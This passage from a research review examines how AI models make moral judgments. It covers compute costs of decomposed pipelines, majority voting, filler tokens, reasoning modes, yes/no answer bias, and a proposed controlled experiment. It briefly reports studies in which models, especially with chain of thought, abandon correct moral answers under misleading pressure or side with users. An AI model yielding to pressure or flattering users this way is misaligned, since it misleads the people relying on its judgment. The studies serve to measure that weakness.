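| Reddit's verdict | Posts | Helps the narrator (%) | Hurts the narrator (%) | Neutral (%) |
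|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault | 14 | 34 | 42 | 24 |
| Narrator not at fault | 86 | 58 | 17 | 25 |

On average, the separate marks favor Reddit's verdict in both groups. A typical post has eight pieces of information. When Reddit sided with the narrator, about 4.7 of them helped the narrator's case and 1.4 hurt it. When Reddit blamed the narrator, 3.4 hurt and 2.7 helped, a margin of less than one. A simple count would probably get most of the first group right and many of the second group wrong.

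One cause is that narrators defend themselves. The instructions allowed Claude to mark an excuse as helpful even if a judge might not believe it. Whether "I didn't know she was that upset" is a good excuse depends on what else the post says. Scoring the excuse in isolation cannot take that into account, and neither can adding up the scores.

The importance ratings might help, since a decisive act would count for more than a weak excuse. The researchers used the marks to study how models change their minds as a story unfolds, and did not combine them into a verdict. These posts would be a weak test of doing so, because always siding with the narrator is already right on 86 of the 100, and the other 14 are too few to measure success on cases where the narrator is wrong.

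A medical task in the same benchmark suggests that direct predictors can respond sensibly to each consideration but combine them badly. Seven open models received a patient's symptoms one at a time and estimated how urgent the case was. Alarming symptoms raised their estimates more than reassuring ones did, and important symptoms changed the estimates more than minor ones did. Yet the models had error rates of 54% to 95% on cases labeled "urgent", and called many of these cases emergencies. A formula that added up the symptom scores could correct this overestimation only if someone used labeled cases to set the boundary between "urgent" and "emergency".

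## Extra computation without added moral structure

A decomposed pipeline usually runs a language model many times per verdict, so any gain could come from the extra computation instead of the moral structure. Researchers have tested extra computation alone in three ways: taking a vote among repeated answers, adding meaningless text before the answer, and letting the model reason freely.

Taking a majority vote over a model's answers to a moral question helps only when the model already leans toward the right answer. Letting the model reason freely before answering has raised its agreement with people in some experiments and lowered it in others. Adding meaningless text improves some models' arithmetic, but no one appears to have tried it on moral cases. No published experiment appears to give a pipeline that scores moral considerations the same amount of computation as the methods it is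 compared with.

### How many calls a verdict takes

The table estimates the number of model calls per verdict from the published descriptions of four systems.

| System | Calls per verdict | What the calls do |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1 | Gives the verdict |
| MoralCoT | 7 | Answers six subquestions, then gives the verdict |
| Delphi-Hybrid, bear example | About 61 | 5 Delphi verdicts, 1 request to GPT-3 for paraphrases, 55 COMET queries |
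| Kaleido | About 208 | Generates 100 considerations, scores the relevance of each, scores the valence of the 8 it keeps |

The Delphi-Hybrid figure assumes that the system queries COMET about all eleven relations for each of five events, and it excludes the paraphrase checks. The original version of SafetyAnalyst needed thousands of queries per request, far more than any of these.

The computation each call takes grows roughly in proportion to the model's size and the amount of text. Kaleido's model has 3 billion parameters and Delphi's has 11 billion. After accounting for model size, Kaleido uses about 57 times as much computation per verdict if all the calls are equally long. That extra computation did not make up for Kaleido's lack of training on the Norm Bank's labels.

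A fair compute budget should count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, because reading can account for much of the computation. MoralCoT resends the story and earlier answers at every step, so if the story takes 100 tokens and each question and answer adds 40, its seven prompts contain more than 1,500 tokens in total, compared with little more than 100 for a direct question. Kaleido also rereads the case each time it scores a consideration.

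### What voting can fix

The simplest way to spend extra computation is self-consistency, a vote among sampled answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time, independently of its other answers. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a single verdict has a 60% chance of being correct, a majority vote over five independent verdicts raises that chance to 68%. If the chance is 40%, the vote lowers it to 32%. With 25 votes, the figures are about 85% and 15%. Voting makes the model's more likely verdict even more likely, so it cannot correct a model that usually gets the case wrong.

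Majority voting can lower accuracy on a test even when the model is right more than half the time. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so a single answer is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over five answers raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so the average falls to 58%.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. It only needs to be the model's most likely answer to that question. For example, a model that chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time will usually benefit from voting.

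For one-word answers, voting is also a poor use of computation. With more samples, the most common answer tends to be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, which a program can read from a single call. Voting can add more when each answer follows different reasoning or responds to a different wording, as with Delphi-Hybrid's paraphrases.

### Counterfactual questions and plain reasoning

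In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) compared voting, free reasoning and structured moral questions on the same model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. They used the Moral Scenarios task from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice tests. Each question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. The model judges whether the first, the second, both or neither is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards.

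In the structured method, the model generates counterfactual questions about each scenario, answers them, summarizes whether the person did something wrong, selects the best of several summaries, and chooses an option. For "I cut many of the children's hair last week", it generates questions about why the person did so and whether the children were happy with the result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

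| Method | No examples, one answer | No examples, five votes | Five examples, one answer | Five examples, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Chain of thought | 53.2 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Counterfactual questions | 66.2 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

Without examples, the counterfactual questions raised accuracy by 9 points over a direct answer, while plain chain of thought lowered it by 4. Voting over five responses made both of the simpler methods worse, so repetition alone probably didn't produce the gain. The counterfactual method did use more computation, since it sampled five responses at each step, or up to 25 per verdict. But the plain chain of thought was a single pass, so the result doesn't show whether equally long free reasoning would have worked as well.

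The comparison with five examples comes closer to matching compute, because both reasoning methods can write one text per vote. Ma and colleagues wrote the example reasoning themselves, following a single line of thought for chain of thought and considering more "if" scenarios for the counterfactual method. Chain of thought led by 2.6 points with one answer, and the counterfactual method led by 1.9 points with five votes. The second lead amounts to 17 of the test's 895 questions and could easily be due to chance. With good examples, the counterfactual structure added little to ordinary reasoning.

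Examples also helped the direct answers, raising their accuracy by 11 points. These examples contained no reasoning, yet the gain was larger than the gain from counterfactual questions without examples.

### How much of the difficulty is the answer format?

Each Moral Scenarios question requires two judgments, and a model gets credit only if both are right. A model that judges each scenario correctly 75.6% of the time, with independent errors, will get about 57.1% of the pairs right. So Flan-PaLM's direct score could reflect fairly good judgments of the individual scenarios.

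The lettered options make the task even harder. Tests on other models in 2023 split each question into two, with one scenario each, which improved accuracy by 37%. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a single scenario has only two possible answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did equally well when it was given both scenarios together and chose between short statements instead of letters. The same change recovered 63% of the lost performance for Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The main obstacle seemed to be translating two judgments into one letter. These tests were exploratory, and GPT-4 did not seem to have the same difficulty.

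This matters for the thought-experiment result because the structured method also changes the format. Its first steps leave out the four options, and the model judges each scenario in words, in a summary, before it sees the letters. The last step also rewords the options slightly. In the 2023 tests, models that judged the scenarios separately and then chose a letter lost only a little of the improvement, although their prompts included no counterfactual questions.

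The Flan-PaLM experiment lacks a control in which the model judges the first scenario, judges the second, and then chooses a letter. If those steps raised accuracy from 57% to about 66%, the counterfactual questions would not explain the gain.

### Adding text that means nothing

Free reasoning adds both computation and content. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, add computation but no information about the problem. The model processes each dot through all its layers, so the dots give it more room to store and combine intermediate results.

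Filler tokens first improved accuracy in small, specially trained models. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It reached 100% accuracy with filler dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included worked solutions whose steps it could carry out in parallel, rather than ordinary step-by-step solutions. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler tokens.

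Newer models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer competition math problems immediately. Adding filler (the numbers 1 to 300) before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. GPT-4.1, however, gained almost nothing. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose from 53% to 68% when the problem was repeated.

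In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains and examined the models' internal states. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the model's internal state at the filler positions, and copying that state from one problem into another made the model more likely to give the first problem's answer. The calculation looked more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like written step-by-step reasoning.

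Even filler changes more than the amount of computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) point out in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that it also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the model distributes its attention. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when they prevented it from drawing on the question, so the model could not have been using the filler positions to solve that problem.

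All of these experiments used math, facts, word puzzles or code. They show that text before an answer can help even if its content is irrelevant, so padding is a useful control for moral pipelines. Repeating the case would be an especially good control, because Kaleido also processes the case again for every consideration. But moral cases may not involve a missing intermediate value, as these puzzles do, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

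### Switching reasoning on

Many current models let users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, with three answers per scenario in each mode. The table shows how often the majority verdict changed when reasoning was on, and how much reasoning each model produced.

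| Model | Verdicts that changed (%) | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 2,639 |

Madur did not collect human judgments, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes were improvements. But agreement with people cannot change by more points than the percentage of verdicts that change, so on these scenarios reasoning could have changed Qwen's agreement by at most 9 points and Claude's by at most 1. Some changes may be noise, since a model's three answers in the same mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

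The models changed their stated ethical framework in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than they changed their verdict. Reasoning therefore sometimes changed a model's justification without changing its verdict. It also brought the models somewhat closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, but created new disagreements on four of the other 79.

A model may produce no reasoning even when its reasoning setting is on. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) found that the low-effort setting produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.1% of calls to Claude Sonnet 5. A study that compares "off" with "low" may therefore be comparing two conditions in which the model rarely reasons, so researchers need to report how many reasoning tokens each model used.

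### Reasoning can repair the answer without improving the judgment

Huang mainly asked whether models answer consistently when the wording changes. A model that says "yes" when asked if it approves of an action should say "no" when asked if it opposes it. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials, varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels.

One measure compares how often a model favors a course of action when "yes" selects it and when "no" selects it:

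b = p(yes selects it) − p(no selects it)

A consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, close to the minimum of −1, so it usually answered "no" to both questions. Reasoning moved its score 0.70 closer to 0.

At its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly stopped favoring an answer because of its position, but it still favored one of the words. GPT-5.6-Luna favored affirmative verdicts even after Huang balanced the words, labels and positions. More reasoning reduced that preference from 0.42 to 0.22 on the same scale.

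Reasoning could raise a model's score on a yes-or-no moral test by reducing a bias toward either "yes" or "no", without improving how the model weighs the case. The same bias could do more damage in a pipeline that uses a yes-or-no question to score each consideration, because it would skew every score in the same direction.

Letting models give their decisions in free text avoids much of this problem. Huang had models from two companies classify these decisions, and the two sets of classifications agreed 99.3% of the time.

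### Does reasoning bring models closer to people?

Studies with human labels give mixed results. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures how readily models side with their users, tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on personal disputes from Reddit. They did no better than the non-reasoning models. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, since most of the models also differed in other ways.

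DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3 make a better comparison because R1 is the reasoning version of V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked models for a verdict either before or after an explanation and checked whether the two verdicts matched. Reasoning helped only minimally when the models shared a base. This test measures stability, so a model could do well on it and still disagree with people.

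The broadest comparison on labeled cases is more favorable to reasoning. Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 open models on four moral datasets and estimated the average gain over asking for a label alone:

| Prompt | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then a label | 3.6 |
| Reasoning from a list of human values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reasoning from first principles | 7.3 |

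Care ethics emphasizes empathy and responsibilities within relationships. The first-principles prompt asks the model to work from basic premises and definitions, without naming a moral theory. Structure seems to have helped, but explicitly moral structure improved on free reasoning by only 0.1 points.

Chakraborty and colleagues had chosen that moral prompt as the best of 32 combinations, using two of the models and the same four datasets. This selection should have favored it, yet its advantage was tiny. But the first-principles prompt was also chosen as the best of six, and it may have led models to write more. One of the datasets comes from Value Kaleidoscope, whose labels GPT-4 wrote, so part of the gain reflects agreement with another model.

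For stronger models, extra computation can lower agreement with people, as automatic chain of thought did for GPT-4 in Kwon and colleagues' tests.

### When reasoning follows pressure

Reasoning can also give a model more chances to accept a bad argument. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models moral questions, then added a claim that experts or most people favored a particular answer. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a misleading claim and corrected a wrong answer after a helpful one.

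Chain of thought raised the first rate from 37.1% to 50.7% and the second from 36.8% to 51.0%. The models changed their answers more often but were no better at distinguishing good pressure from bad. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 moral responses in which a model had changed its answer under misleading pressure and found that the pressure had distorted the reasoning itself in 82% of them.

Much of the average increase comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which changed correct answers 11.5% of the time without chain of thought and 90.7% with it. Excluding that model, the average rises only from 40.3% to 45.7%. In the published table, six models changed correct answers more often with chain of thought and three did so less often.

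A more serious problem with the comparison between right and wrong pressure is that, before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time on questions with two options, which is no better than guessing. The questions came from ETHICS, on which Kaleido and Delphi did much better than chance. If the models' answers have no relation to the labels, we should expect them to comply equally with pressure toward the right answer and pressure toward the wrong one. The experiment is better evidence that chain of thought can make some models easier to sway than evidence about their moral discernment.

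### An experiment that could separate the causes

These studies suggest an experiment that could show why a pipeline helps. It would use the same base model, the same human-labeled cases, and the same total budget of input and output tokens for every method.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model gives a verdict immediately |
| Padding | The model sees the case repeatedly, or sees filler, before it answers |
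| Voting | The model writes several short chains of thought, and the most common verdict wins |
| Free reasoning | The model writes one long chain of thought with no moral headings |
| Scored list, model decides | The model lists and scores considerations, reads the result and gives a verdict |
| Scored list, formula decides | A weighted sum turns the same scores into a verdict |
| Shuffled scores | The list stays the same, but the scores move to different considerations |
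| Irrelevant list | The considerations and scores come from an unrelated case |

The direct answer cannot use up the token budget, so it serves as a reference point. Every other condition should use about the same number of tokens. In the last two conditions, the model and the formula should each give a verdict.

All conditions also need the same access to labels. If the formula learns its weights from 200 labeled cases, the other methods should receive those cases as examples or use them to adjust their cutoff between "acceptable" and "wrong". Otherwise the test would be as uneven as the one for COMETH. The models should give their verdicts in free text, so a bias toward "yes" or a particular letter does not affect the comparison.

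Shuffling the relevance scores within a case is informative only when the list contains considerations both for and against the action. If every consideration opposes the action, shuffling them leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Researchers could also exchange scores between cases, as Li and colleagues did with SafetyAnalyst.

The test must be large enough to detect small differences. If exactly one of two methods is right on a share d of the cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

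√(d / n)

where n is the number of cases. With d at 20%, the 148 stories in MoralExceptQA would give a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 2,000 cases, the margin would be about 2 points.

### How to read the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Padding does as well as the scored list | Rereading or extra processing is enough |
| Voting or free reasoning does as well as the scored list | General computation or reasoning explains the gain |
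| The scored list beats free reasoning, and an irrelevant list removes the gain | The moral considerations help |
| An irrelevant list gives the same gain | The length or form of the prompt helps, whatever its content |
| Shuffled scores give the same gain | Listing considerations helps, but scoring them does not |
| The formula beats the model on the same scores | The model scores considerations better than it combines them |
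| The model beats the formula on the same scores | The sum misses something that the model can use |

A correct list can outscore an irrelevant one without improving on free reasoning. Suppose free reasoning and the correct list both score 78%, while the irrelevant list scores 70%. The 8-point gap would show only that the list affects the model's answers and that an irrelevant one can lower its score.

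The last result in the table also needs a follow-up test, because the model may do better than the formula by ignoring the scores and judging the original case. Researchers could check this by showing the model only the scored list. If its accuracy then fell below the formula's, the earlier advantage probably came from details in the case that the list left out.

### Which comparisons exist

Researchers have already run several parts of this experiment. Ma and colleagues compared direct answers, voting, free reasoning and structured questions on one model, but they did not equalize computation across the methods or use scores. Chakraborty and colleagues compared direct answers, free reasoning and moral prompts on many models, but did not test voting or a formula.

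Kwon and colleagues tested a formula that combined GPT-4's feature scores, but they never gave GPT-4 those scores before asking it for a verdict. Their tests therefore don't show whether the formula combined the scores better than GPT-4 would have.

The tests with altered considerations are also incomplete. Li and colleagues shuffled SafetyAnalyst's scores only for harmful requests and only with the formula. Liu and colleagues inserted correct moral foundations into a model's reasoning but did not try foundations from an unrelated case, which would have shown how much any list of the same length helps.

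No published experiment appears to give the same scored list to both a model and a formula and compare the results with free reasoning that uses equal computation. The amount of computation needed is unlikely to be the obstacle. With eight conditions, 2,000 cases and an average of 20 calls per verdict, the experiment would take 320,000 calls, about a quarter as many as Huang made to study yes-or-no answers.
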